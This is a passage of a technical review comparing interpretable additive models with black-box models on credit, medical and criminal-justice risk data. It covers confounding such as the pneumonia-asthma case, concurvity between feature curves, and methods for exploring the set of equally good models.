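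The last two columns matter more to a card company. At these rates, the EBM would catch about 375 of the 492 frauds and raise about 34 false alarms, while XGBoost would catch about 404 and raise about 97. Which result is better depends on what a missed fraud costs compared with a blocked customer. The balance between frauds caught and false alarms also depends on each model's alarm threshold. Fazel and colleagues set XGBoost to give each fraud ten times the weight of a normal payment, which makes it raise more alarms.

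The EBM's readability is of little use on these data. To protect customers' privacy, the publishers replaced 28 of the 30 features with mathematical combinations of the original ones, named V1 to V28. An analyst can see that a low value of V14 is a strong sign of fraud, but can't tell what V14 means. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to test how accurately an additive model detects fraud, but not whether investigators would learn anything from its curves.

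### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan. The training data therefore leave out everyone the lender refused, which can distort the model's curves.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have several missed payments, and 400 of them would default if approved. The lender approves only 100, each because an employee found something reassuring, such as a wealthy relative who will help. Ten of the 100 default. If the training data omits these reassuring details, a model trained on the approved loans will estimate a 10% default risk for applicants with several missed payments, although the risk across all such applicants is 40%. A lender that replaced its employees with this model would approve many more of these applicants and lose money.

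A standard accuracy test cannot reveal the error, because the test data also contain only approved borrowers. Every AUROC for loans in this section therefore measures only how well a model ranks people who have already passed one lender's checks. A black-box model would learn the same false pattern as an additive one.

With an additive model, a reader may at least notice that something is wrong. In the Taiwan data, Chen and Ye found that the default rate rose with the length of the latest payment delay up to three months, but was lower at four. They suggest that customers with a bad record may no longer be able to get credit and so be missing from the data, and that collection agencies may have pressed the customers furthest behind hard to pay. Chance could also play a part, since such long delays were rare.

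The NAM's curve for this feature started to fall after two months. The monotone version's curve didn't fall, but it was almost flat beyond two months, which Chen and Ye also consider wrong. A constraint can stop a model from treating the latest payers as safer, but it can't supply the missing information about how risky they are. A lender could get that information by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the extra losses.

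### Changes over time

Credit models have to predict how future borrowers will behave, but economic conditions and lending rules change. Chen and Ye split their data at random, and Koklev did the same for four of the five datasets, so the test borrowers in these splits came from the same period as the training borrowers. Such tests probably overstate the accuracy a lender would get on next year's applicants.

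The trade-credit comparison tested the models on later years, and every model's AUROC fell, by about 5% over two years. The test period included the pandemic, so the decline may be unusual. Simulated profits were more stable, so a lender might see a need to retrain every year if it tracked only the AUROC, but not if it tracked profits.

Even a split by date can overstate accuracy. Lending Club loans ran for three or five years, so in August 2015 nobody knew how most of the recent loans would end. Schwartz and colleagues still trained on the final outcomes of loans issued as late as July 2015. Koklev left out all loans from 2016, but that one-year gap between training and test loans is still shorter than the loan terms. A lender at the time would have had to train on much older loans or count only defaults within the first year or so.

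## Accuracy in medical and criminal-justice risk prediction

Hospital records have a similar weakness to loan records, in that they show how patients did under the treatment they received, not how they would have done without it. On most hospital datasets, additive models rank patients about as well as black-box models. But an accurate model can still be dangerous to act on, and the best-known example comes from pneumonia research.

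### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large US project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they considered the networks too risky to use on patients.

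Their worry came from a less accurate method that learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

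Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if sent home, but only 5% die in intensive care. If hospitals treat them all in intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5%, about half the 11% rate for all pneumonia patients. A triage system trained on these records would class patients with asthma as low risk and send them home, where 20% would die.

The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as dropping the asthma feature or leaving asthma patients out of the training data. They still rejected the networks because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually prompt care, and a network could then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk.

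Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with tree-based additive models, the forerunners of today's EBMs. They used 46 features, including medical history, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days of going home. The AUROCs were:

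| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models were the most accurate on the pneumonia data, but the test group included only about 470 deaths, so small differences could be due to chance. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* repeated the comparison on five random splits of the same data. An EBM without feature pairs averaged 0.853, compared with 0.848 for boosted trees and 0.837 for logistic regression, so using readable curves did not reduce accuracy on this problem.

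### Repairing the pneumonia model

The additive model learned the same misleading pattern, but asthma had its own term, which anyone looking through the graphs could find. According to Caruana and colleagues, an analyst can repair the model by deleting the term, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

Deleting the term is easier than redrawing it, but may leave the predicted risk too low. In the example above, an asthma patient who is average in other respects would then get a predicted risk of about 11%, when the risk at home is 20%. Redrawing the term could correct this, but a doctor would have to supply the number, because hardly any of these patients went without intensive treatment and so it can't be estimated from the data.

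Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds heart disease. The 1990s neural network had probably learned these patterns too, but nobody noticed because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. Deleting only the asthma term would still leave the predicted risk too low for a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease.

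A standard accuracy test cannot show whether a repair is right. The test patients with asthma also received intensive care and mostly survived, so raising their predicted risk lowers the model's measured accuracy. Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under the usual care. However, it needs repair before doctors use it to choose that care.

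The graphs also revealed a problem with how hospitals had recorded the data. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120. If a hospital connected the model to a monitor and entered a healthy rate of 80, the prediction would rely on a part of the curve for which there was no patient data.

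### Thousands of terms for readmission

The readmission study was a harder test of both accuracy and readability. Caruana and colleagues trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 patients from 2013, with 3,956 features per patient. The additive model with pairwise interactions almost exactly matched the accuracy of boosted trees.

The team showed only the top six terms for each patient. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, four of the six were counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. For another patient with the same predicted risk, all six were drug doses, mostly for cancer or the side effects of cancer treatment.

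A list of six terms leaves out most of the calculation. The second patient's six drug terms add up to 1.54 log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Going from the overall readmission rate of 8.9% to 93% takes roughly 4.9 log-odds, so the six terms account for less than a third of the difference and the other terms account for the rest. A doctor can check the listed reasons against the patient's notes but can't tell from those reasons alone whether the whole prediction makes sense.

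### Deaths in intensive care

In the earlier results from Agarwal and colleagues on the MIMIC-II intensive-care data, the NAM (0.830) and the EBM (0.835) were about 0.01 behind XGBoost (0.844). A different black box makes the loss look bigger. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* includes a random forest that scored 0.860 on MIMIC-II. Its results on five medical datasets were as follows, where the last column is the better of a random forest and boosted trees:

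| Dataset | Patients | Logistic regression | EBM without pairs | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 457 | 0.869 | 0.855 | 0.854 |
| Hospital deaths (Support2) | 9,105 | 0.803 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| Pneumonia deaths | 14,199 | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| Intensive-care deaths (MIMIC-II) | 24,508 | 0.793 | 0.834 | 0.860 |
| Intensive-care deaths (MIMIC-III) | 27,348 | 0.785 | 0.812 | 0.820 |

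On the three datasets where the black box outperformed the EBM, the EBM closed about half to three quarters of the gap between logistic regression and the black box. The heart-disease dataset is too small to show whether the methods differ in accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the NAM's MIMIC-II curves with doctors. Most matched medical knowledge. For example, risk was lowest at a heart rate of 60 to 80 and fell steadily as patients scored better on a coma scale. One curve unexpectedly showed a lower risk of death for patients with AIDS than for other patients, but the doctors thought it was probably right. AIDS is a relatively treatable reason for being in intensive care, and a patient admitted for it is usually not there for something more dangerous. The curve compares people who are already in intensive care, so it would mislead anyone who applied it to the general population.

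Other curves probably reflect treatment, as with asthma. The risk of death rises with bilirubin, a waste product from the breakdown of red blood cells, but drops above 50. Agarwal and colleagues believe patients start to receive dialysis and other critical care at this level. A hospital that used this model to decide who needs dialysis would risk withholding it from the patients it helps most. Similar small drops in risk at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 probably mark the points where doctors begin stronger treatment.

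The team had no explanation for a dip near a bilirubin level of 35 or for a small rise in risk at ages 18 and 19. It came up with its other explanations after seeing the curves, when medical reasons are fairly easy to think of, and nobody tested those explanations.

### Tests on later patients

Hospitals change their treatments and see different patients over time, so recent clinical studies often test a model on patients from later years. In *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict heart muscle damage after non-cardiac surgery. They used operations at the university hospital in Tübingen, Germany, from 2014 to 2021 for training and those from 2022 and 2023 for testing. The EBM had an AUROC of 0.730, ahead of a random forest (0.703), XGBoost (0.698) and logistic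 regression (0.665). A version of a standard clinical risk index scored 0.524, hardly better than guessing.

The EBM did well even though the team tried only 10 combinations of settings for it and 50 for the other methods. Its lead is less certain than the published interval of 0.720 to 0.740 suggests, because a standard formula gives roughly 0.71 to 0.75 for a test group of only about 2,300 operations. The results apply only to patients whose doctors ordered a blood test for heart damage (9,824 of 296,928 surgical stays). These patients were older and sicker than the rest.

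With far more data, the differences in accuracy between models almost disappear. Habbous, Austin and colleagues (2026), in *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, predicted which of 12.1 million adults in Ontario would die within a year. The AUROC was 0.926 for logistic regression, 0.931 for an EBM with 20 feature pairs and 0.933 for CatBoost, the best black box. All the scores are high partly because the population includes both 20-year-olds and 90-year-olds, whose risks of dying are easy to tell apart.

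EBMs with fewer pairs or none scored 0.926 or 0.927, but the team trained them for only 50 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01. By the arithmetic given earlier for small steps, that recovers only about 40% of an effect. The better EBM had 1,000 rounds as well as more pairs, so the study doesn't show how much the pairs helped. The test patients in this comparison were a random 30% of the same population. The team tested only CatBoost on a later group, adults alive at the start of 2024. Its AUROC was still 0.933, but it now underestimated the risk of death.

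*Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* reports an AUROC of 0.864 from 39 people at one centre. The interval around this estimate runs from 0.736 to 1.000, so a hospital can learn very little from it.

### Heart transplants and charts made from black boxes

Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, predicted death within a year of a heart transplant using a US registry of 50,356 adults, 10% of whom died within the year. They trained the models on transplants from 2000 to 2016, chose settings on those from 2017 to 2019, and tested on 9,255 from 2020 to 2022. This was a demanding test because the rules for allocating hearts changed in 2018. The share of patients in intensive care before their transplant rose from 30% in the training data to 55% in the test data.

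When trained directly on the patients' outcomes, an EBM (AUROC 0.647) and a spline GAM (0.645) performed about as well as XGBoost (0.646), a black-box model. A NAM (0.615) did slightly worse than logistic regression (0.620). None of the models predicted deaths well, probably because the registry lacks important information about the patients and the surgery.

The main purpose of the study was to test PRiSM, a method that converts an existing black-box model into a nomogram. A nomogram is a chart that gives points for each feature and converts the total into a risk. PRiSM works as follows:

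1. Set one feature to the same value for every patient, run the black box on all of them and average the log-odds. Repeating this for other values gives a curve for that feature.
2. Do the same for every pair of features, and keep only the part that the two single curves don't explain. With 22 features, this gives 22 curves and 231 surfaces.
3. Use the patients' actual outcomes to choose which curves and surfaces to keep and how much weight to give each. A penalty on the weights removes the weak ones.

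A PRiSM chart takes its shapes from the black box, whereas an EBM trained directly learns the shapes of its curves from the outcomes. In the chart, the outcomes determine only which shapes stay and how strongly they count. The chart makes its own predictions and can replace the black box, so it is not a post-hoc explanation. Shorter charts go through an additional stage in which small neural networks, each taking one or two features as input, relearn the shapes from the outcomes, which makes these charts much more like a NAM.

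| Black-box model | Original AUROC | Full chart | Short chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.644 (26 terms) | 0.646 (11 terms) |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 (30 terms) | 0.641 (10 terms) |
| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 (22 terms) | 0.624 (8 terms) |

Pigot and colleagues decided in advance that a chart must keep at least 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUROC exceeded 0.5, even at the low end of its confidence interval. All the full charts met this requirement, but among the short charts in the table, only the one made from XGBoost did.

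The method is most useful to a hospital that relies on a model it can't retrain, such as a published risk score. A hospital starting from patient data could train an EBM, which was just as accurate here. However, the EBM had 42 terms, including 20 heat maps, while the short XGBoost chart had 11 curves and no heat maps.

In tests on later patients, the original neural network predicted about 24% more deaths than occurred, and its full chart predicted 18% more. AUROC does not measure this kind of error. In the same tests, every model, including the EBM, ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients, with AUROCs lower by 0.030 to 0.069. Pigot and colleagues think this gap comes from the features and the patient group, because it appeared with every method.

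### From predictions to patients

None of these studies compared patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors didn't, so they cannot show whether using it would help anyone live longer. Sailer and colleagues came closest to measuring a practical effect by calculating how many blood tests their EBM could avoid. Under European guidelines, 2,091 patients in the test group would have three tests each, or 6,273 in total. Testing only the 1,711 patients the EBM labelled as high risk would take 5,133 tests, 18% fewer.

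If the hospital used the EBM instead of the guidelines to select patients, it would do 1,140 fewer tests but find about 28 fewer cases of heart damage. Heart damage occurred in 28.6% of the patients the guidelines selected and 33.3% of those the EBM selected, or about 598 and 570 cases. The study has no data on how much treatment helps the patients whose damage is found, so it can't establish whether the reduction in testing justifies finding fewer cases. Both Sailer and colleagues and Pigot and colleagues call for prospective studies, which would follow patients while doctors use the model.

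Using a model can also make it less accurate. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk with better treatment, fewer of those patients die, and the prediction looks too high. If the hospital then retrains the model on its new records, the model could underestimate the risk for patients who need that treatment, as in the asthma example.

### Predicting re-arrest from the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and US courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, as part of an investigation into racial bias in the score. Researchers now use these records to train models.

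A NAM trained by Agarwal and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.737, and a version with separate outputs for men and women had 0.739. The gain was larger for women, from 0.716 to 0.723, but the AUROC for women varied by about 0.02 between test portions, so the gain could easily be due to chance. In the second version, charge severity mattered almost twice as much for women as for men.

Agarwal and colleagues state that the NAM is as accurate as black-box models on the COMPAS data, but the table they cite has no COMPAS results. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* compares models on COMPAS, using 6,172 defendants and six features. The AUROC was 0.743 for an EBM, 0.745 for boosted trees and 0.727 for logistic regression. The EBM was therefore almost as accurate as boosted trees, and neither was much more accurate than logistic regression.

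### Setting the race curve to zero

The NAM's race curve gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white or Asian defendants whose other features were the same. Agarwal and colleagues propose keeping race in the model during training and then setting its curve to zero. They argue that if developers remove race before training, the model will reproduce its effect through features correlated with race, making the bias harder to find and remove.

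A simple linear score shows what this achieves. Suppose the score adds 0.3 for belonging to group A and 0.1 for each earlier arrest, and people in group A have two more earlier arrests on average. The average gap between the groups is then 0.5. The three options give these results, assuming equally large groups and a standard deviation of three arrests within each:

| Treatment of the group feature | Weight per earlier arrest | Average gap between groups |
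|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| Remove it before training | 0.115 | 0.23 |
| Set it to zero after training | 0.100 | 0.20 |

Setting the curve to zero after training, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, works slightly better than removing the feature before training. However, 40% of the gap remains because the groups differ in earlier arrests.

In a real NAM, the race curve may not contain the whole effect of race. Agarwal and colleagues trained the COMPAS model with the output penalty and feature dropout described earlier, which spread a shared effect over correlated features. Deleting the race curve would leave in place any part of the race effect captured by other curves.

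Other evidence suggests that the remaining features can largely substitute for race. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, removing race from an EBM and retraining it raised overall prediction error by only 0.1%. Error for Asian defendants rose by 6%, but there were only 31 of them. The study did not test setting the race curve to zero after training.

Setting the race curve to zero also makes the model predict fewer re-arrests among Black defendants and more among white defendants than the records show, because the other curves were fitted alongside the race curve. This is an improvement only if the records are unfair.

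### Arrests and offences

Re-arrest records may well be unfair, because they show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other, so the re-arrest rates are 30% and 20%. A model trained on arrests would learn a gap of 0.54 log-odds between groups that reoffend at the same rate.

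Setting the group's curve to zero would close that gap, but both groups would get a predicted risk of about 25%, well below the 40% who reoffend. The model would also still count earlier arrests against people in the more heavily policed group, who would have longer arrest records for the same past behaviour.

The AUROC can't show whether removing the curve was right, because researchers calculate it from the same arrests. In this example, zeroing the curve would lower the measured AUROC even though it removes a false difference, and the AUROC would fall in much the same way if the groups actually differed in how often they reoffend. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need evidence about crimes that did not lead to an arrest, such as victim surveys.

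Court decisions also distort the records, because a defendant held in jail has little chance of being arrested again. When a judge refuses bail because of a high risk score, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released, which could have shown that the score was wrong.

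## Why equally accurate models can draw different curves

Setting a race curve to zero removes the effect of race only if that curve contains all of it, and the data often don't determine which curve an effect belongs to. Two models can then make almost the same predictions while their graphs show different features as important, or even show the same feature raising the outcome in one model and lowering it in the other.

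### A feature and its exact copy

Suppose a table contains a feature x and an exact copy of it, and the outcome is 2x. A model can fit this as x + x, with the same rising line for both columns, or as 3x − x, with a falling line for the copy. The predictions are identical, but a reader of the second version would conclude that higher values of the copy lower the outcome. The lines (1 + c)x and (1 − c)x fit equally well for any number c.

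All of these pairs fit the data equally well, so the training method determines which one the model learns. An EBM's small steps and a NAM's output penalty both tend to split the effect evenly between the two columns, while an algorithm designed to use few features gives the whole effect to one column. A monotone constraint on both curves rules out 3x − x but still allows every split from 2x + 0 to 0 + 2x.

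Two models that gave the same predictions when two columns were identical can give different ones once the columns differ. If a new form records x₁ = 5 in the first column and x₂ = 4 in the second, the model x₁ + x₂ predicts 9 and the model 3x₁ − x₂ predicts 11.

Exact copies of a feature are easy to find and delete, but near copies cause much the same problem. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and the outcome is x1 + x2. If their correlation is 0.9, the incorrect model 3x1 − x2 has a mean squared error equal to 21% of the outcome's variance. The error falls to 2% at a correlation of 0.99 and to 0.2% at 0.999, which an accuracy test on noisy data could easily miss.

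### Concurvity

Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani named the general problem concurvity in 1989. It exists when some set of curves, not all of them flat, adds up to a constant for every case in the data:

g1(x1) + g2(x2) + ... + gK(xK) = constant

If a set of feature curves sums to a constant, adding any multiple of those curves to a model changes its graphs but not its predictions, as long as the model's constant term is adjusted to cancel the amount added. In practice the sum is usually only close to constant, so the predictions change slightly.

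Ordinary correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight line, so it can miss concurvity completely. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one feature is a random number Z drawn from a bell curve and the other is its absolute value, |Z|. Their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped curve over Z reproduces |Z| exactly. When the outcome was |Z|, a NAM used both features, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

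Concurvity can also involve many features at once. If total debt is the sum of three independent debts with equal spread, its correlation with each of them is only 0.58. Yet adding a slope to the total's curve and subtracting the same slope from each of the other three curves still leaves every prediction unchanged.

More flexible curves make the problem worse because they give the model more ways to approximate one feature's contribution using other features. *NeuralProphet*, a forecasting model, adds a daily curve to a weekly one. A pattern that repeats every day also repeats every week, so a detailed enough weekly curve can contain the daily pattern. When Siems and colleagues built each curve from 400 pairs of waves, both curves developed rapid wiggles that cancelled each other out. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that if one term of an additive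 model is a flexible deep network, as in NAMformer, the data may not determine the separate terms at all.

The problem has affected public policy. In 2002, as the US Environmental Protection Agency was finishing a review of particulate air pollution, researchers found that a widely used GAM program could overestimate pollution's effect on health and understate the uncertainty. According to Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), the discovery delayed the review. Pollution varies with season and weather, so studies had used smooth curves to separate its effect on health from theirs. The program's default settings stopped the fitting too early, and its shortcut for calculating uncertainty worked badly under concurvity.

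### Similar accuracy, different stories

Chang, Tan and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* They trained nine additive models on ten classification datasets with 457 to 284,807 cases, and repeated the training on five random splits. One model was an ordinary EBM without pairs. Another was an EBM that always adds its next tree to the feature that reduces the error most, instead of rotating through the features. A third, FLAM, is a statistical method that penalises every change in a curve's height, which produces flat stretches with few jumps.

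Real data do not come with known curves, so the team also made 30 artificial datasets. They fitted five kinds of GAM to each of six real datasets and used each fitted model to generate new outcomes for the real cases. On each artificial dataset, the algorithm whose curves were closest to the known ones scored 100 and the one furthest away scored 0. The last column takes each algorithm's worst score across the five kinds of generator and averages it over the six datasets:

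| Algorithm | Average AUROC on real data | Worst-case match to known curves |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.866 | 38 |
| XGBoost with one cut per tree | 0.866 | 52 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 54 |
| EBM, best feature first | 0.862 | 23 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20 |

The top four models differ by 0.002 in AUROC, yet their curves can support opposite conclusions. On the COMPAS data, the best-feature-first EBM (AUROC 0.745) showed no effect of race on re-arrest, while the splines (0.743) showed a strong one. FLAM's curve for length of stay in jail was flat, while the spline curve rose steeply. Someone who trained only one of these models would not see the disagreement.

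Each algorithm also tends to produce the kind of shape it is built to draw. Splines matched smooth artificial curves well and jagged ones badly. On the intensive-care data, they smoothed over the sharp drop caused by filled-in blood-oxygen values and underestimated the risk for patients on either side of it. Tree-based models made the opposite mistake, drawing a jump at a systolic blood pressure of 225 and a drop at 175 even when smooth splines had generated the outcomes. Treatment thresholds are the usual explanation for such features in the real data, but because trees can also produce them from smooth data, that explanation needs evidence from outside the curves.

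### Rare groups and the case for trees

Models that concentrate on few features can miss patterns in small groups. An algorithm that always picks the feature that most reduces total error may never use one that cuts the error by 10% for 1% of people, because that reduces the total by only about 0.1%. The algorithm may also capture the effect of race through a correlated feature, so that the race curve looks flat although the predictions still differ by race.

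On COMPAS, the sparser, best-feature-first EBM had a prediction loss 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. On census data about income, its loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for people whose race was recorded as "other". These figures support the argument only weakly. Each COMPAS test portion contained only about five Asian defendants, and the best-feature-first EBM did better than the ordinary one for the 11 Native American defendants.

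Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs because they were accurate, spread effects over many features and could show sudden changes. They ranked five methods on six properties, and the ranks added up to 12.5 for the EBM, 13 for XGBoost, 17 for FLAM and 22 for splines (lower is better). One of the six properties is using many features, which an analyst who wants a model with few features would count as a fault. Without it, the totals are 11.5 for the EBM, 9 for XGBoost, 12 for FLAM and 19.5 for splines. The preference for trees over splines therefore still seems well supported for data with jumps, but the EBM's lead over FLAM shrinks from 4.5 to 0.5, and FLAM was better at recovering the known curves.

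### Penalising overlap between curves

Siems and colleagues propose to reduce concurvity during training by minimising

prediction error + λ × average of |Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))| over all pairs of features

The correlation here is between the features' contributions, not their raw values. If no two contributions are correlated, their variances add up, so the contributions can't cancel. The penalty works for any model trained with gradients, including NAMs.

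They trained NAMs on California house prices from 60 random starts, with and without the penalty. Without it, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other, and with it both were nearly flat. In a related test over a range of penalties, the average correlation fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, while typical error rose 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64, or roughly $6,000 per house. That is a large increase, nearly as big as the gap by which the original NAM trailed a deep network on these data.

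The penalty probably lowers accuracy partly because some of the overlap it removes is real. If two correlated features both matter, their correct contributions are correlated too, and the penalty pushes the model away from them. Latitude and longitude are a likely example. With the penalty, their importance fell into two clusters across the random starts, which suggests that training often favoured one of them, depending on the start.

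Nor does the penalty leave only one possible drawing. Suppose x is evenly spread between −1 and 1, the table contains an exact copy, and the outcome is x. One drawing is

f1 = x/2 + |x| and f2 = x/2 − |x|

The two contributions add up to x and have zero correlation, so the penalty is zero. But f1 falls until x = 0 and then rises, while f2 rises and then falls, so each slopes the wrong way over half its range. Siems and colleagues tested identical features and saw contributions that were uncorrelated but still clearly related in a nonlinear way.

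### The argument against calling the curves interpretable

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue that researchers should be much more cautious about calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. Centring fixes the height of each curve, and purification can determine which effects belong in a curve and which in a heat map, but neither resolves concurvity. Zhang and colleagues use two artificial examples to show that the usual remedies for concurvity don't resolve it either.

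The first example is about feature selection, which removes redundant features before or during training. The outcome depends on X1, X5 and X6, but X5 is almost exactly the square of X3. A NAM with the three correct features had a typical error of 0.528, and one with X3 in place of X5 had 0.539. Results varied about as much between random starts, by roughly 0.01. A selection algorithm could therefore keep either feature, and a reader of the finished model would not learn that the other was a candidate.

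More data would help in this example, because X5 contains a little noise that X3 can't predict. By a rough calculation, the best possible errors are 0.500 with X5 and 0.502 with X3, and a few thousand test cases would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the two features were exact copies, no amount of data would distinguish them.

Siems and colleagues tested two penalties on the same seven features. An L1 penalty, which pushes weak curves to zero, ranked the three correct features highest but left the average correlation between contributions at 0.21, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary NAM. The concurvity penalty also ranked those features highest and lowered the correlation to 0.03. Each penalty reduced explained variance by about 1.5 percentage points.

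The other example from Zhang and colleagues is the formula

min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2

where the two features have a correlation of 0.9. As the concurvity penalty increased, the NAM's curves became less correlated but stayed related in a nonlinear way, so a reader still couldn't tell what each feature contributed. Zhang and colleagues suggest a penalty that detects nonlinear dependence as well.

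The description of −0.1·x1 and −0.1·x2 as the individual effects is debatable. Raising x1 slightly increases the outcome by 0.9 per unit if x1 is the smaller of the two and decreases it by 0.1 per unit if x1 is the larger. The average is +0.4 per unit, so two rising curves in a GAM are a sensible summary of this formula. The example is good evidence against the penalty but weaker evidence against additive models.

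Another reply is that good methods often agree. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to California house prices in four different ways, including a NAM, backfitting and boosted trees. The curves matched where data were plentiful and differed mainly at the extremes, where a handful of districts determined them. Di Cecco concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training.

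That conclusion is too strong for features that overlap, as Di Cecco partly concedes. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms are correlated above 0.8, so the data determine the sum of their curves much better than either curve alone, and the methods may agree only because they share a bias toward smooth shapes. The comparison also covers only one dataset. On COMPAS, the algorithms learned different effects for race even though each of the two largest racial groups had thousands of defendants.

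Black-box models have the same ambiguity. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) finds that post-hoc explanations become less faithful to the data when features are highly correlated, because models that work differently internally can be equally accurate.

### Averaging many models

An ensemble makes curves steadier, but not necessarily more correct. Liyanage and Thayasivam note that averaging the copies inside an EBM barely changes the bias, meaning the errors that all the copies share. For example, if every copy splits an effect evenly between two features, the average will too.

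Averaging can also hide disagreement between runs. Suppose two features always have the same value, x. Half the runs draw the first feature's curve as 2x and the second's as 0, and the other half do the reverse. The average draws both curves as x, which no single run produced. The faint lines in NAM graphs show the individual runs, so the reader can at least see the disagreement.

### Exploring all the good models

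Zhang and colleagues conclude that experts should see many good models instead of one. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates this set for GAMs whose curves are made of a few steps.

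Once the positions of the steps are fixed, a model is just a list of step heights, or a point in a space with one dimension per step. The good models form a region without dents or holes, and the method fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside it. In most of their tests, Zhong and colleagues accepted models whose loss was up to 1% above the lowest. Fitting the ellipsoid took 300 to 1,100 seconds on three datasets, but after that a computer can quickly search it for models with a particular property:

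- **The range of a feature's importance.** In data on diabetes, blood glucose was important even in the good model that relied on it least, so its importance does not depend on which model an analyst happens to train.
- **A model that fits an expert's request.** The blood-pressure curve in the same data jumped at about 60. The search found a good model with a steadily falling curve in 0.04 seconds. When a user asked for the steps on both sides of the jump to have the same height, no good model complied exactly, and the closest one kept a small step.
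- **How common a jump is.** One intensive-care curve had a deep dip at a blood-oxygen measure of about 330. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had the dip, and in some of the others the curve jumped up instead.

The bin with the dip contained only 0.012% of the patients, or about three people if the dataset had its usual 24,508, so the curve's height there hardly affects the loss. Many more patients would have the filled-in value of 332, so this dip is probably in a neighbouring bin.

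This approach hides less of the ambiguity than the other remedies do. Zhong and colleagues also found that EBMs trained on resampled data were too similar to reveal the full range of good models. But the sampling treats every point in the ellipsoid as equally likely, so the figure of 7,012 in 10,000 is not a 70% probability that the dip is real. The 1% limit is a choice, and a wider limit would admit more varied curves. There are also many possible sets of step positions, and Zhong and colleagues leave open how a person could take them all in.

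### What a curve can tell a reader

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The curves show exactly how the model computes its score, so a reader who only wants to know that needs nothing else. In a model that computes 3x − x, with 3x for the feature and −x for its copy, the second term does lower the score as the copy rises.

This is the right reading for explaining a lender's decision. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans and ranked each applicant's features in two ways. One ranking credited only features the model used, by how far each moved the score from its average, much like a GAM's centred contributions. The other shared credit with correlated features, including ones the model ignored. When they replaced the top-ranked features with average values, the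 predicted risk fell much further under the first ranking, because changing a feature the model ignores cannot change its output.

A researcher who wants to know how the outcome varies in the data needs more than the fitted model. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Sharing credit among correlated genes identified more of the 40 than crediting only the genes the model kept.

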